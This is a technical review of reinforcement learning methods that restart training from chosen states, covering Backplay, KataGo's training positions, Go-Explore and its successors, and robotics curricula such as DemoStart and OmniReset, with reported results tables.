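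When training began only at the ordinary start, the agent learned almost nothing useful. A bomb kills any player nearby, including the one who laid it, so a beginner that lays bombs usually blows itself up. The agent learned to stop using them, which kept it alive longer but left it no good way to win. Starting at random points in the demonstrations also failed. Backplay learned to beat the competition winner, whether the demonstrations covered four maps or 100. It still worked, with more variation between runs, when the demonstrations followed the player that came second. An extra reward of 0.1 for collecting items did not bring the other two methods close to Backplay.

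On ten maps it had never seen, the agent won 416 of 1,000 games. That is about twice the roughly 20 per cent that each of four equal players would win, allowing for ties. Its win rate ranged from 18.3 to 85.3 per cent across the maps. The ten rates average 53 per cent, which is higher than its overall rate of 41.6 per cent, so the agent must have played more of its games on the harder maps. It won more than 80 per cent of its games on about half of the 100 training maps, so some of its skill was specific to those maps. It also threw bombs, which no earlier competitor had done.

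### When the order of start points matters

Resnick and colleagues conclude that the curriculum becomes vital as the environment becomes more complex, probably in large part because episodes get longer. In a maze with a 40-step demonstration, one random start point in ten is within four steps of the goal, compared with one in 200 in a Pommerman game that lasts 800 steps. Their theorem predicts this penalty for random start points.

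Mistakes are also more serious in the longer games. A wrong turn in a maze wastes a few steps, and the agent may still reach the goal by chance. In Pommerman, a mistake often loses the game, so an untrained agent that starts in the middle will nearly always lose and has few wins to learn from.

Montezuma's Revenge is slightly different because it has rewards all along the route. The agent therefore does learn something from random start points, as Hosu and Rebedea found, but mainly how to collect the nearest reward. To match a 15-minute demonstration, it has to link every stretch to the next without losing all its lives, which is easier if it already knows the later stretches. Neither team tested the effects of length and the severity of mistakes separately, so the results fit this explanation but don't prove it.

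The two teams disagree about whether the start point should move on a fixed timetable or wait for the agent to succeed. Salimans and Chen also tried a timetable, but found that on Montezuma's Revenge the start point had to respond to the agent's success. Resnick and colleagues tried waiting for a certain success rate, which worked but took too long. They think the agent only needs to see enough states to judge roughly how good they are, without mastering each one. They also found that moving the start point too fast did harm, while moving it too slowly only wasted time. Both teams could be right if difficulty varies more along the route in Montezuma's Revenge, where a long climb may be easy and the jump after it hard. A timetable that suits the climb would then move on from the jump too soon.

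### Human positions in Go

A program that plays Go or chess against itself gets a result from every finished game, so results are plentiful. In AlphaZero, the best-known program of this kind, a neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a tree search uses this output to look ahead. The network then learns to predict the moves the search preferred and the final result. Because every game begins at the ordinary opening position, the program learns mostly about positions that its own play leads to, but restarts can expose it to others.

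*Updates and a New Run*, a post on the blog of the trading firm Jane Street, describes such an experiment with KataGo, an open-source Go program modelled on AlphaZero. The aim was to solve problem 120 of the 1713 Japanese collection Igo Hatsuyoron. Many players consider this problem the hardest ever composed in Go, and earlier programs had failed at it almost completely. A strong KataGo network trained for another week on 28 GPUs, starting about 70 per cent of its games from the problem and the rest from an empty board.

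A sixth of the games on the problem began at its first position. The others began partway through known lines of play, which came from human solutions and from some of the lines KataGo preferred in the first few days. Lines of play branch, so positions near the end vastly outnumber earlier ones. The training program therefore weighted its choice of starting positions to make each turn number about equally likely. KataGo received only the positions, not which moves people thought best.

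By the end of the week, KataGo had confirmed most of the surprising moves that people had found, including a very strange one that it rediscovered only in the last few days. It also found new moves that changed the expected result from Black winning by three points to White winning by one or two. Early human analysis supported these moves but wasn't conclusive. No comparison run started only from the problem's initial position, so it isn't clear how much the human lines helped.

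Human positions helped less with ordinary play. Towards the end of a training run that finished in June 2020, KataGo's developers used human and other outside data for 5 to 10 per cent of games. Besides a starting point, some of these positions supplied a hint that made the search look harder at an unexpected good move. *Experimental Neural Nets*, the release notes for these networks, says they may be slightly weaker in games against earlier versions, perhaps because they had to learn shapes that rarely come up in self-play. Later networks were much stronger, but the project's training history attributes this to lower learning rates. According to the project's documentation, outside data isn't necessary for top-level play, but it brings mild benefits against some opponents and clearer ones for people who use the program to analyse human games.

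### Repairing a weakness with chosen positions

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an opponent trained specifically to beat the Go program KataGo. It lures KataGo into forming a ring of stones, a kind of position KataGo rarely met, and then captures the ring. It won 97 per cent of its games against a strong 2022 version of KataGo. In December 2022, David Wu, KataGo's main developer, began starting a small share of its self-play games from positions in which this attack was under way. Wu picked these positions by hand, but they came from the attacking program's games rather than from human play.

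At first, these positions accounted for 0.08 per cent of games. The share grew to a few tenths of a per cent as online Go players found other versions of the ring, according to *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024). KataGo learned to defend well against the original attacker, but Tseng and colleagues then trained a new one that won 65 per cent of games against the December 2023 version. Wu added positions from its games to the training in February 2024, but another new attacker won 56 per cent against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions before each move. Both attackers still used variations of the ring that people find easy to handle.

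So the restarts fixed the weakness they covered, but not closely related ones. A larger share of games with these restarts might have helped more. Tseng and colleagues also tried nine rounds of training in which KataGo played 18 per cent of its games against the latest attacker, but new attackers still beat the resulting program, so the problem goes beyond the choice of start positions. The researchers suspect self-play itself, because a program that only plays an opponent with the same blind spots gets little incentive to explore them.

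### Positions from the program's own games

Other board-game systems choose start positions without human help. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (Trudeau and Bowling, 2023) introduced Go-Exploit, which begins some games at the ordinary start and the others at random positions from an archive. The archive holds positions from earlier games or positions that the search considered but did not play. After equal amounts of training, different versions of Go-Exploit beat AlphaZero in 64 to 67 per cent of games of Go on a small 9 by 9 board and 59 to 64 per cent of games of Connect Four.

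Go-Exploit finished about twice as many games as AlphaZero for the same amount of training data, because games that start partway through are shorter. All the positions in one game share a single result, so more games gave its network more evidence about which positions were winning. Go-Exploit also saw more positions from late in the game. The benefit comes from these two differences and has little to do with finding a rare reward. Go-Exploit's network predicted results better than AlphaZero's even in games from the ordinary start, the only kind AlphaZero had trained on.

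The advantage shrinks as the program improves. Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero*, found that Go-Exploit led early in training but finished behind AlphaZero in 9 by 9 Go and in the board game Hex. Their explanation is that a strong program already plays most archived positions well, so a random choice rarely lands on a useful one. They start half the games from positions that the program has misjudged badly. For a position s at turn t, in a game that ends at turn T with result z, they define the regret as

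$$\mathcal{R}(s_t) = \frac{1}{T-t}\sum_{i=t}^{T}\left(V(s_i) - z\right)^2,$$

where V is the search's estimate of the result after the chosen move. Regret is high when the program was confident of the wrong result for much of the remaining game. Each time the program replays a position, it updates the regret, so positions it has mastered gradually drop out.

Across Go, Othello and Hex, this method finished an average of 77 Elo points ahead of AlphaZero, equivalent to winning about 61 per cent of games against it. It also improved a network that was already strong, raising its win rate against KataGo from 69.3 to 78.2 per cent, while further training with AlphaZero or Go-Exploit made no meaningful difference. Each method got the same number of positions but not the same computing time. Choosing positions by regret made training about 25 per cent slower with the small networks and 3 per cent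 slower with the large one, so extra time can't explain much of the gain against KataGo.

Not all recent chess programs use restarts. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, started about half of the training games after up to eight random moves. The other half began at archived self-play positions, where the program tried a promising move that it had passed over. The program became very strong after 2.5 days on eight GPUs, but Braun did not measure how much the restarts contributed. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) describes a program that uses varied openings only for its first batch of games. After that, every game begins at the normal first position, so that the program trains on the positions its own play produces.

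## How does Go-Explore find its own states to restart from?

Go-Explore stores the states it reaches in an archive, returns to one of them and explores from there. This lets it find start states without human demonstrations. At first the archive holds only the game's ordinary start state. The basic form of the search needs no neural network, because it returns to a state by restoring a saved game and explores by pressing buttons at random.

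### Detachment and derailment

Ecoffet and colleagues designed Go-Explore to avoid two failures that they blame for earlier methods' poor results. Most of those methods used intrinsic motivation, an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar states that shrinks as the agent revisits them.

Detachment means losing track of a promising area. The 2019 paper *Go-Explore* gives the example of an agent that starts each episode between two mazes. The agent explores half of the west maze, then wanders into the east maze by chance and explores all of it. By then it has probably forgotten the route through the west maze. It has also used up the novelty reward along that route, so no reward leads it back to the unexplored half.

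Derailment means failing to get back to a known state because the agent keeps experimenting on the way. Suppose a promising state is 100 precise actions away and the agent replaces 5 per cent of its actions with random ones. If any random action spoils the route, the agent arrives about once in 170 attempts. Cutting the random actions to 0.1 per cent gets it there about 90 per cent of the time, but it then explores from that state with only one random action in 1,000. The ideal policy would be predictable in familiar places and random in new ones. Ecoffet and colleagues doubt that training produces this by itself, because neural networks often give confident outputs for inputs unlike their training data.

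### The archive loop

Go-Explore separates returning from exploring. It also groups similar states into cells and keeps one saved state per cell, since an archive of every distinct screen would be far too large. Each round has five steps:

1. **Select.** The program draws a cell from the archive at random, favouring those it has seen least. A cell's weight is $1/\sqrt{C+1}$, where C is the number of earlier explorations that passed through it. A cell with C = 0 is ten times as likely to come up as one with C = 99.
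2. **Return.** The program restores the saved state, with no experimenting on the way.
3. **Explore.** It takes 100 random actions. Each has a 95 per cent chance of repeating the one before, so the character tends to keep moving in one direction.
4. **Map.** It works out which cell each new state belongs to.
5. **Update.** It adds any new cell to the archive, along with the saved state, the score and the actions that led there. If the cell is already in the archive, the new route replaces the old one when it has a higher score, or the same score in fewer steps.

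When Go-Explore finds a better route to a cell, it doesn't update the stored routes that pass through that cell, because two states in the same cell can differ and the later actions might not work from the new one. It does reset some of the cell's counts, which makes it more likely to explore from there again.

### How much human knowledge the cells contain

The choice of cells determines what the program counts as new. In the simplest version, the program shrinks each frame to a tiny grey image, and frames that produce the same image share a cell. The 2019 version used images of 11 by 8 pixels with eight shades of grey, settings that the researchers found by trying many combinations. The 2021 version adjusts the image size and the number of shades during the search. It scores each candidate setting on a sample of recent frames with

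$$O = \frac{H}{\sqrt{\left|\,n/T - 1\,\right| + 1}}, \qquad H = -\frac{1}{\log n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \log p_i.$$

Here n is the number of cells that the setting produces, T is the target number, and pᵢ is the share of frames that fall in cell i. H is 1 when the frames are spread evenly over the cells. An even spread over T cells therefore scores 1, and one over 2T cells scores about 0.71. The formula has no game-specific terms.

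The other version uses knowledge of the game. On Pitfall, a cell is a room number and a rough position in the room. On Montezuma's Revenge, it also includes the level and the keys the character holds. Small hand-written programs read these facts from the screen. For Montezuma's Revenge, the researchers also changed the selection weights. A cell one level below the highest reached gets a tenth of its usual weight. At each location, the cell with the most keys gets a bonus of 1, as much as a cell gets for being completely unexplored.

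People specified that rooms, keys and levels matter, but not where the search should go. In the 2019 experiments, this knowledge cut the average number of frames needed to finish the first level of Montezuma's Revenge from 640 million to 58 million. The 640 million average excludes the 43 per cent of runs that never finished the level. On Pitfall, the search with small grey images found 22 rooms and no reward, while the search with game knowledge found all 255 rooms. Many rooms in Pitfall look almost identical, so the search with grey images grouped different places into the same cell.

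### Turning trajectories into a policy

The search produces trajectories, fixed lists of actions that work in a game where nothing varies, but a change in timing can make them useless. Ecoffet and colleagues therefore add a second phase, called robustification, in which the best trajectories replace the human demonstration in Salimans and Chen's backward algorithm. They add randomness to the game during this phase, so the policy has to learn to handle it.

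In the 2019 experiments, only 40 per cent of attempts to learn from a single trajectory succeeded, but all five attempts with ten trajectories did. The 2021 version also begins some episodes from the game's normal start throughout training, so it can find a good policy for the whole game before the moving start point has reached the beginning of any trajectory.

Robustification takes more frames and hardware than the search. In the 2021 experiments without game knowledge, the search ran for 2 billion frames before the researchers extracted the trajectories, and robustification then ran for 10 billion frames on most games. The search used one machine without a graphics processor, while robustification used eight machines with one graphics processor each.

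The search can also find routes that no policy can follow reliably. Ecoffet and colleagues describe a robot that has to cross a busy road, with a bridge some distance away. A search that saves its progress after every lucky step will eventually cross the road directly. Because that route is shorter, it replaces the bridge route in the archive. In the next episode the cars are in different places, and the stored actions no longer work.

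### The Atari scores

The table gives average scores on the two hardest games. Every test began with a random wait of up to 30 steps and used sticky actions, with the usual 25 per cent chance of repeating the previous action.

| Version of Go-Explore | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall |
|---|---|---|
| Resets, no game knowledge | 43,791 | 6,954 |
| Resets, with game knowledge | 1,731,645 | 102,571 |
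| Returns by a policy, with game knowledge | 97,728 | 20,093 |
| Average human | 4,753 | 6,463 |

The best earlier scores under these conditions were 11,618 on Montezuma's Revenge and 0 on Pitfall. Even without game knowledge, Go-Explore beat the average human on all eleven games that Ecoffet and colleagues robustified, which they chose because exploration was hard or earlier programs still scored below people. The margin was small on Pitfall. Agent57, published at about the same time, also surpassed humans across the Atari games. It scored 18,756 on Pitfall, but without sticky actions.

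With game knowledge, Go-Explore beat the human world record of 1.2 million on Montezuma's Revenge. A limit of 400,000 frames per game kept its score from going higher. Without the limit, one agent often passed 40 million points, because the levels after the third are nearly identical and it could keep repeating them. On Pitfall, special selection weights made no real difference, so most of the gain from game knowledge there probably came from the cells themselves.

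Robustification often produced policies that scored higher than the trajectories found by the search. On Montezuma's Revenge without game knowledge, the average rose from 24,758 points for the trajectories to 43,791 for the policies. On Gravitar, however, it fell from 13,385 to 7,588.

### Returning with a policy instead of a reset

When a saved state can't be restored, the agent has to travel back to it. The third version in the table trains a goal-conditioned policy, a network that receives a target cell as part of its input and chooses actions to reach it. Distant cells are hard to learn to reach, so the program gives the network one cell at a time along the best known route. Reaching each cell earns 1 point of extra reward, and reaching the last earns 3. The agent can take shortcuts by skipping up to nine cells ahead. If it gets stuck, the program makes its actions more random until it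 moves on, so it experiments only where necessary.

After returning to a cell, the agent either acts at random or uses the policy to head for further cells, with equal probability. The policy discovered about four times as many new cells as random actions did, because an agent that has learned to cross one obstacle can cross similar ones elsewhere. This version needs no separate robustification. It should also avoid the busy-road problem, since the agent has to cross again on every return and would rarely succeed except by the bridge.

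The version that doesn't restore simulator states scores much lower than the reset version with the same game knowledge. On Montezuma's Revenge, the two used similar numbers of frames, 12 billion against about 11 billion for the reset version. The Pitfall comparison is less even, at 10 billion against about 16 billion. Scores for the version without resets were still rising when training stopped. These results show that archive restarts can work without a simulator that restores states, but performance was considerably worse, at least on Montezuma's Revenge.

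### The robot shelf task

Ecoffet and colleagues also tested Go-Explore on a simulated robot arm that has to pick up an object and put it on one of four shelves, two of them behind latched doors. The arm receives a reward only when the object reaches the right shelf. An agent trained with PPO alone for a billion frames never received a reward. Go-Explore's search found successful trajectories for all four shelves within 20 million frames.

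Here the cells recorded the rough position of the gripper, whether it was touching or grasping the object, whether the object was on the target shelf, and the positions of any door and latch. Because these cells contain a lot of information about what matters in the task, the researchers tested how much they contributed by giving the same cells to an agent with intrinsic motivation, which earned extra reward for visiting rare cells. That agent found no task reward in 2 billion frames, so the cells alone can't account for Go-Explore's success.

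This second agent also provides the most direct evidence of derailment. In each of 20 runs, the arm discovered how to close both fingers around the object. But it apparently couldn't repeat this in 18 of them, where it reached that position less than a tenth as often as it merely touched the object, even though the position earned a larger bonus.

For robustification, the researchers took ten trajectories from each search that shared as little of their history as possible. In some, the robot threw the object onto the shelf, and in others it set the object down gently. Of 200 robustification runs, 198 produced a policy that succeeded more than 98.5 per cent of the time over a long stretch of training. Ecoffet and colleagues report this as a 99 per cent success rate.

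### Archive states and human states compared

Go-Explore's archive covers many routes, including dead ends and places a person would avoid, whereas a human demonstration covers one route and whatever the person happened to do along it. In Pitfall, the archive reached every room in the game. But Go-Explore discards most of this variety for training. On Atari, robustification starts from states along ten high-scoring trajectories, so the start states cover about as little as ten demonstrations would. The ten trajectories come from separate searches, because good trajectories within one search shared most of their actions.

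Human demonstrations and search also require different resources. Salimans and Chen needed only a 15-minute recording, whereas two billion frames of search equal more than a year of continuous play, though a simulator runs through them much faster. In 2019, a search with game knowledge took an average of 54 minutes to finish the first level of Montezuma's Revenge on one machine with 22 processor cores. A person can also demonstrate a task without first deciding what a cell should be. Once the search works, it can produce more trajectories with only computing time, while each new human demonstration needs a player.

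On Montezuma's Revenge, the search produced more useful start states than the human demonstration did. According to *Go-Explore*, the human demonstration scored 71,500 points without finishing the third level. The trajectories from the search scored 35,200 to 51,900, but all of them finished that level. Policies trained on them averaged 666,474 points, about nine times as many as the agent trained from the human demonstration. The researchers attribute this to the later levels being similar to level 3, so an agent that had learned to finish level 3 could also play them.

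Go-Explore also used more demonstrations and a modified training algorithm, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using human or machine start states. Even with these changes, robustification on Pitfall failed in 2019 when it used the full trajectories. It succeeded only after the researchers cut them to roughly half their length, which gave an average of 59,494 points. The 2021 version, with further changes, reached 102,571.

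### Later searches

Later researchers have tried to remove the hand-designed parts of Go-Explore. Mhammedi and Cohan (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, do without cells. They run many copies of the game at once, usually in four groups. When a copy loses a life, the program replaces it with a clone of the highest-scoring copy in its group. If several are tied, it picks the one in the least familiar state, as measured by a neural network's prediction error. When every copy in a group dies, the program moves each one back by up to 20 saved points, which lets them escape positions where death is already certain. Exploration failed when the researchers removed the measure of familiarity.

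The search took at most 600 million frames per run, with sticky actions on throughout. After backward training, the policies averaged 196,312 points on Montezuma's Revenge and 101,972 on Pitfall. The Pitfall score almost equals Go-Explore's score with game knowledge, but the Montezuma's Revenge score is still far lower. The researchers still provided some human guidance by turning off Pitfall's timer during the search and treating any loss of points in that game as a death. As with Go-Explore, training the policy took far more frames than the search.

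*TopoExplore* (Carlson, 2026) keeps the cells but changes how the program selects them. It detects areas that the agent has walked all the way around without entering, which visit counts can't show. It then gives extra weight to the cells around the edges of these areas, with more weight for larger areas. Every failed attempt to enter from a cell reduces that cell's share, and after enough failures the program treats the area as sealed. TopoExplore found the goal in 167 of 189 test worlds, compared with 152 for Go-Explore. In the worlds that both solved, it took a median of 126,000 steps, compared with 186,000 for Go-Explore. The score on Montezuma's Revenge didn't change, because the agent rarely goes all the way around a room without entering it.

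Carlson also used the method to collect training data for a navigation policy, with an explorer that walked to each target instead of resetting. In unfamiliar buildings, the policy trained on these trajectories succeeded 58 per cent more often than one trained on the shortest routes. The policy learned by imitation rather than by restarting, but the result suggests that efficient demonstrations can leave out states that a learner needs in its training data.

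### Language models that choose where to return

*Intelligent Go-Explore* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2024) uses a language model to make the decisions. GPT-4 reads descriptions of the archived states, picks the most promising one, chooses the actions to try from there, and decides which new states are interesting enough to keep. The researchers replaced the model's choices one at a time to see which decisions mattered. The table shows success rates on an arithmetic puzzle, a grid world where the agent has to put one object next to another, and a text game about cooking.

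| Version | Arithmetic puzzle | Grid world | Cooking game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model makes all three decisions | 100% | 84% | 92% |
| Random choice of state | 96% | 48% | 76% |
| Archive keeps every state | 93% | 64% | 64% |
| Random actions | 68% | 24% | 0% |
| Original Go-Explore | 38% | 4% | 0% |

Choosing good actions mattered most. Choosing where to return helped more in the two longer tasks than in the puzzle, which takes only three moves. The original Go-Explore was unlikely to do well in this comparison, because it usually searches for millions or billions of steps and the grid world allowed only 250. Lu and colleagues say the model supplies human notions of what is interesting, which it learned from text. The agent reaches every state itself, but human judgement again influences which ones become start states.

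*Dual-Scale World Models for LLM Agents Towards Hard-Exploration Problems* (Kim and Hwang, 2025) adds a record of how the agent reached its best scores and why it then got stuck. A language model uses this record to estimate what each state has led to so far and what it might lead to if the agent overcame the obstacle. In the text game Zork, for example, the agent reaches a cellar but can't get past a troll without a sword. The model marks the cellar as worth returning to, although a record of scores alone would rate it poorly. On a set of text games, the method performed about as well as the best reinforcement learning systems while using 100 to 800 times fewer interactions. The reported scores are the highest each run reached, and the method doesn't train a policy that could repeat them.

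The same approach can choose restart points within a language model's own reasoning. *First Return, Entropy-Eliciting Explore* (Zheng, Xing and colleagues, 2025) looks for places in a written solution where the model was very uncertain about what to write next. It then returns to those places and generates several continuations, which show how promising each partial solution is without a person grading the steps. On competition mathematics problems, this made training more stable and increased the proportion of fully correct solutions.

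Unlike Lu and colleagues, *State2State* (2026), which collects target states for training language-model agents, explores with random actions. Random exploration takes less compute, and the paper also argues that a language model would favour states that resemble human tasks and so collect a less varied set. Both papers may be right, since Lu and colleagues measured how quickly an agent solved a given task, whereas *State2State* aims to cover states that no human task would lead to.

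## How are chosen start states used in robotics?

A robot's goal is usually a particular arrangement of objects, such as a plug in its socket. Researchers can often describe the finished state even when they don't know how to reach it, which gives them more ways to choose start states than they have in most games. Early methods worked backwards from the finished state or started from human demonstrations. OmniReset, a 2026 method, uses a script to generate start states across the whole task, and it outperformed three methods that learn from demonstrations. No human supplied the demonstrations in that comparison, so the result isn't evidence that human start states limit a robot's performance.

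### Working backwards from the goal

The reverse curriculum of Florensa and colleagues needs only one example of the finished state. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The program takes states from its current list, which at first contains only the finished state. From each one, it moves the robot at random for 50 time steps, until it has collected 10,000 states.
2. It picks 200 of these at random and adds 100 useful start states from earlier rounds, so that the policy doesn't forget what it has learned.
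3. The policy trains from these start states.
4. The program keeps the states from which the policy reached the goal between 10 and 90 per cent of the time. These form the list for the next round.

The policy rarely receives a reward from start states where it succeeds less than 10 per cent of the time, and it has little left to learn from those where it succeeds more than 90 per cent of the time. The program estimates these success rates from the training episodes, so selecting the start states between the two limits requires no extra practice. When the researchers removed this selection and began the random movements from every earlier start state, the policy learned more slowly.

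The program could also create new states by slightly changing the robot's joint angles, but a small change at the shoulder moves the hand a long way and may put it inside another object. A state that the robot reaches by moving is always physically possible, but this method requires reversible dynamics, as when an arm pulls a ring off a peg.

In one of the tasks, a simulated arm with seven joints has to insert a key into a lock, turn it 90 degrees clockwise, push it forward and turn it back. The tip of the key can start anywhere within 40 cm of the keyhole. When training episodes began at random positions in this range, the arm succeeded only about 2 per cent of the time, and those successes started very close to the final position. Training from random positions on the ring-and-peg task led to success about 10 per cent of the time, but the ring was already on the peg in about 14 per cent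 of the test positions. With the reverse curriculum, the arm learned to solve both tasks from a wide range of distant positions.

In *Automated curriculum generation for Policy Gradients from Demonstrations*, Srinivasan, Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues (2019) studied an agent that follows written instructions in a grid world. They took their start states from 1,000 demonstrations by a scripted expert because random movements sometimes led straight back to the goal. On one level, an agent that began one step from the goal and moved at random ended up back at the goal 34 per cent of the time.

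This curriculum let the agent learn to unlock a door and pick up an object, a task that ordinary training never solved, in about 1.5 million frames. But it didn't help on levels with long demonstrations. On one level where demonstrations averaged 53 steps, the agent needed 79 million frames with the curriculum and 58 million without it. Ordinary training could already find the reward there, so the curriculum made the agent spend much of its time practising stages it didn't need.

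### Resets to human demonstrations

*Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (Nair, McGrew and colleagues, 2017) taught a simulated robot arm to stack blocks using 100 demonstrations that people recorded in virtual reality. Some training episodes began at a random moment in a random demonstration, and the goal was to reach that demonstration's final arrangement of blocks.

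The method also trains the policy to copy the demonstrators' actions, but only where the agent estimates that those actions are better than its current choice. The start states are therefore not the only source of human influence. To measure what the resets added, the researchers trained agents with and without them. They used two rewards, one given only for a complete stack and the other based on the number of blocks in place.

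| Blocks in the stack | Reward | Success without resets | Success with resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | All-or-nothing | 99% | 97% |
| 3 | All-or-nothing | 99% | 89% |
| 4 | All-or-nothing | 1% | 54% |
| 4 | Per block | 91% | 73% |
| 5 | Per block | 49% | 50% |
| 6 | Per block | 4% | 32% |

Resets helped when the agent would otherwise have got stuck. With a reward for each block, the agent may learn to stop early, because adding another block could knock down the others. Starting with a taller stack shows it the higher reward it would get by continuing. On easier tasks the agent doesn't need this help, and the resets shift its practice towards the end of the task and make it overestimate future rewards. The six-block figures come from one run of each method, and the four- and five-block figures from two, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

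Sometimes one hand-picked start state is enough for a robot to learn a task. Nair and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a robot had to pick up a block and hold it at a target position. The robot learned this easily when half its episodes began with the block already in the gripper, and never learned it without those starts. Picking such a state by hand is much harder when the robot has to move several objects, but a demonstration supplies many useful states without anyone having to identify them.

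### Starting in mid-air

Some useful states last only a moment. *DeepMimic* (Peng, Abbeel and colleagues, 2018) trained simulated characters to perform flips, kicks and other movements from recordings of human performers. Each recording lasts a few seconds and contains poses but no motor commands, so the policy can't copy actions and instead earns a reward at every moment for matching the recorded pose.

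Reference state initialisation starts each training episode at a random moment in the recording. For a backflip, this often puts the character in mid-air. A character that always starts on the ground has to learn a coordinated jump before it can discover that rotating in the air earns more reward. It also has little reason to jump until it can land, because a failed landing lowers its reward. Starting in mid-air lets a character practise the rotation and landing before it has learned to jump.

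Peng and colleagues compared this method with training from a fixed start. Every test began at the fixed start, and the maximum score was 1.

| Movement | Score after training from random moments | Score after training from a fixed start |
|---|---|---|
| Backflip | 0.791 | 0.730 |
| Sideflip | 0.823 | 0.717 |
| Spinkick | 0.848 | 0.858 |
| Walk | 0.980 | 0.981 |

The two backflip scores are close, but the character trained from the fixed start never learned to flip. It made a small backwards hop and stayed upright, which presumably earned a high score because it matched the parts of the recording where the performer was standing. The scores alone therefore understate how much the start states mattered.

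Most of these results come from a single training run, although Peng and colleagues observed consistent behaviour across several. In both columns, training episodes ended as soon as the character fell. Without this rule, the backflip score dropped to 0.379 even with random starting moments, because the character could imitate the movements while lying on the ground.

### Choosing which demonstration states to practise

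Nair et al. and Peng et al. both drew start states at random from the whole demonstration. Later methods choose them based on what the policy can already do.

Tao, Shukla and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Forward Curriculum Learning for Extreme Sample and Demo Efficiency*, divide training into two stages. The first moves the start point backwards, as Salimans and Chen did, but does so separately for each demonstration. People may solve the same task in different ways, so one demonstration can be much harder to learn from than another. The start point moves back only after the agent succeeds several times in a row from there, and the program spends more time on demonstrations where progress is slow. The program also gives the agent less time when the start point is closer to the goal, to avoid wasting practice on failed attempts.

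The agent trained on simulated manipulation tasks with five demonstrations each. When each demonstration had its own moving start point, the agent needed an average of 241,000 steps before it could succeed from the beginning of every demonstration. When all the demonstrations shared one moving start point, it needed 415,000. With random start points, it still hadn't succeeded after a million steps.

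At the end of this stage, the policy can solve the task only from starting positions like those in the demonstrations. In the second stage, the program samples a set of ordinary start states and gives priority to those from which the policy sometimes succeeds. At first these are close to the demonstrated positions, but they spread outwards as the policy improves. This addresses the problem that Resnick and colleagues illustrated with their binary tree, where a single demonstration doesn't help with most possible starting points. The second stage helped most when there were few demonstrations. It clearly improved results on picking up a cube with one demonstration, and on inserting a peg with ten or fewer.

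Tao and colleagues' method solved all 21 of their main tasks with at most five demonstrations each. The demonstrations came from people, scripts or motion-planning programs, depending on the set of tasks. So the method doesn't depend on human demonstrations. No task used all three sources, so we can't tell from these results which is best.

Bauza, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *DemoStart*, combined the two stages into one. Their simulated robot has an arm and a three-fingered hand, and it receives a reward only for completing the task. The program picks an ordinary start state and then eight states from one demonstration, ordered from the beginning to the end. It tries each start state four times without training on the results:

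- If the policy fails every time, the program moves on to the next state, which is usually easier.
- If the policy succeeds every time, the program discards the list and draws a new one.
- If the results are mixed, the policy trains on 50 episodes from that state.

Like Florensa and colleagues' selection, this favours states of medium difficulty. A state from which the policy succeeds half the time gives mixed results in 87.5 per cent of checks, compared with about 4 per cent for a state with a 1 per cent success rate. Because the program tries the hardest states first, it stops using the demonstration once the policy can make progress from the ordinary start. This also limits practice from awkward states, such as holding the object poorly, that a skilled robot would never reach.

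Bauza and colleagues tested parts of the method on inserting a plug into a socket:

| Start states used for training | Success in simulation |
|---|---|
| Ordinary starts only | 0% |
| Mostly random demonstration states | 0% |
| The same, but only states with at least one success | 0% |
| The same, but only states with both successes and failures | 97.2% |
| Full method | 99.6% |

The policy reached 97.2 per cent success when training excluded states it had already mastered. It failed completely when those states were included, probably because easy episodes near the end of the task dominated the training data.

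The demonstrations did not have to be good. Twelve showed a person inserting a plug that was already upright, and eight showed a person only turning it upright. The robot learned to combine the two skills, although no single demonstration covered the whole task. In another task, placing a screwdriver in a cup, the demonstrators took a median of 93.2 seconds and the trained policy took 3.5. The main drawback is the computing time, because the program discards most of the episodes it runs.

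Moving the start point doesn't make up for an unstable learning algorithm. In *PBCS*, Matheron, Perrin and Sigaud (2020) moved the start point back along a route found by a search program, in mazes where the agent can move in any direction. Their agent couldn't reliably solve mazes larger than two cells by two, which they attribute to known weaknesses of the learning algorithm. When they saved the policy each time learning broke down and trained a new one for the earlier part of the route, the chain of policies solved much larger mazes.

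### OmniReset

The OmniReset method of Yin and colleagues replaces demonstrations with a script and doesn't put the start states in any order. Before training, the script calculates 1,000 ways to grasp the object. It then generates four kinds of start state:

| Kind | Object | Gripper |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching | Anywhere on the table | Anywhere in the working area |
| Near the object | Anywhere on the table | At or close to one of the grasps, open or closed |
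| Stable grasp | Anywhere in the air above the table | Holding the object |
| Near the goal | At the goal or slightly displaced from it | At or close to one of the grasps |

For the last kind, the script places the object at the goal and dislodges it with small random forces, much as Florensa and colleagues used random movements. The script discards any state in which objects overlap. Only the reaching states resemble what the robot faces when it must do the whole task.

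Every task uses the same reward:

$$r = r_{\text{success}} + r_{\text{dist}} + r_{\text{reach}} + r_{\text{smooth}} + r_{\text{term}}$$

The first reward term is 1 when the object is at the goal. The next two add up to 0.1 each, for bringing the object closer to its goal position and for keeping the gripper near the object. The last two penalise large or jerky movements and unsafe states. The distance and reaching terms are a mild form of reward shaping, though they contain nothing specific to one task and the project's web page says that OmniReset needs no shaping. Florensa and colleagues found that a reward for getting closer to the goal made learning considerably worse on their key task, so good coverage of start states may make such a reward safe here. Yin and colleagues report that moderate changes to the reward weights made little difference.

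OmniReset's success with unordered start states is surprising, since random demonstration states failed completely for Bauza and colleagues. It likely works partly because OmniReset runs more than 64,000 copies of the simulation at once, so even a small share of successful episodes gives the policy plenty to learn from in each update. With fewer copies, it made progress from states near the goal but not on the whole task. Yin and colleagues also report that the policy learns in a backward order without a curriculum, succeeding first from states near the goal and then from states farther away.

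### The comparison with demonstrations

Yin and colleagues compared OmniReset with three methods, each of which received 100 demonstrations:

- **BC-PPO** adds a term to ordinary training that rewards copying the demonstrated actions. Its episodes always begin at reaching states.
- **DeepMimic** starts at random moments in the demonstrations and adds a reward for following them.
- **Demo Curriculum** chooses demonstration states according to the policy's success rate, in the style of DemoStart.

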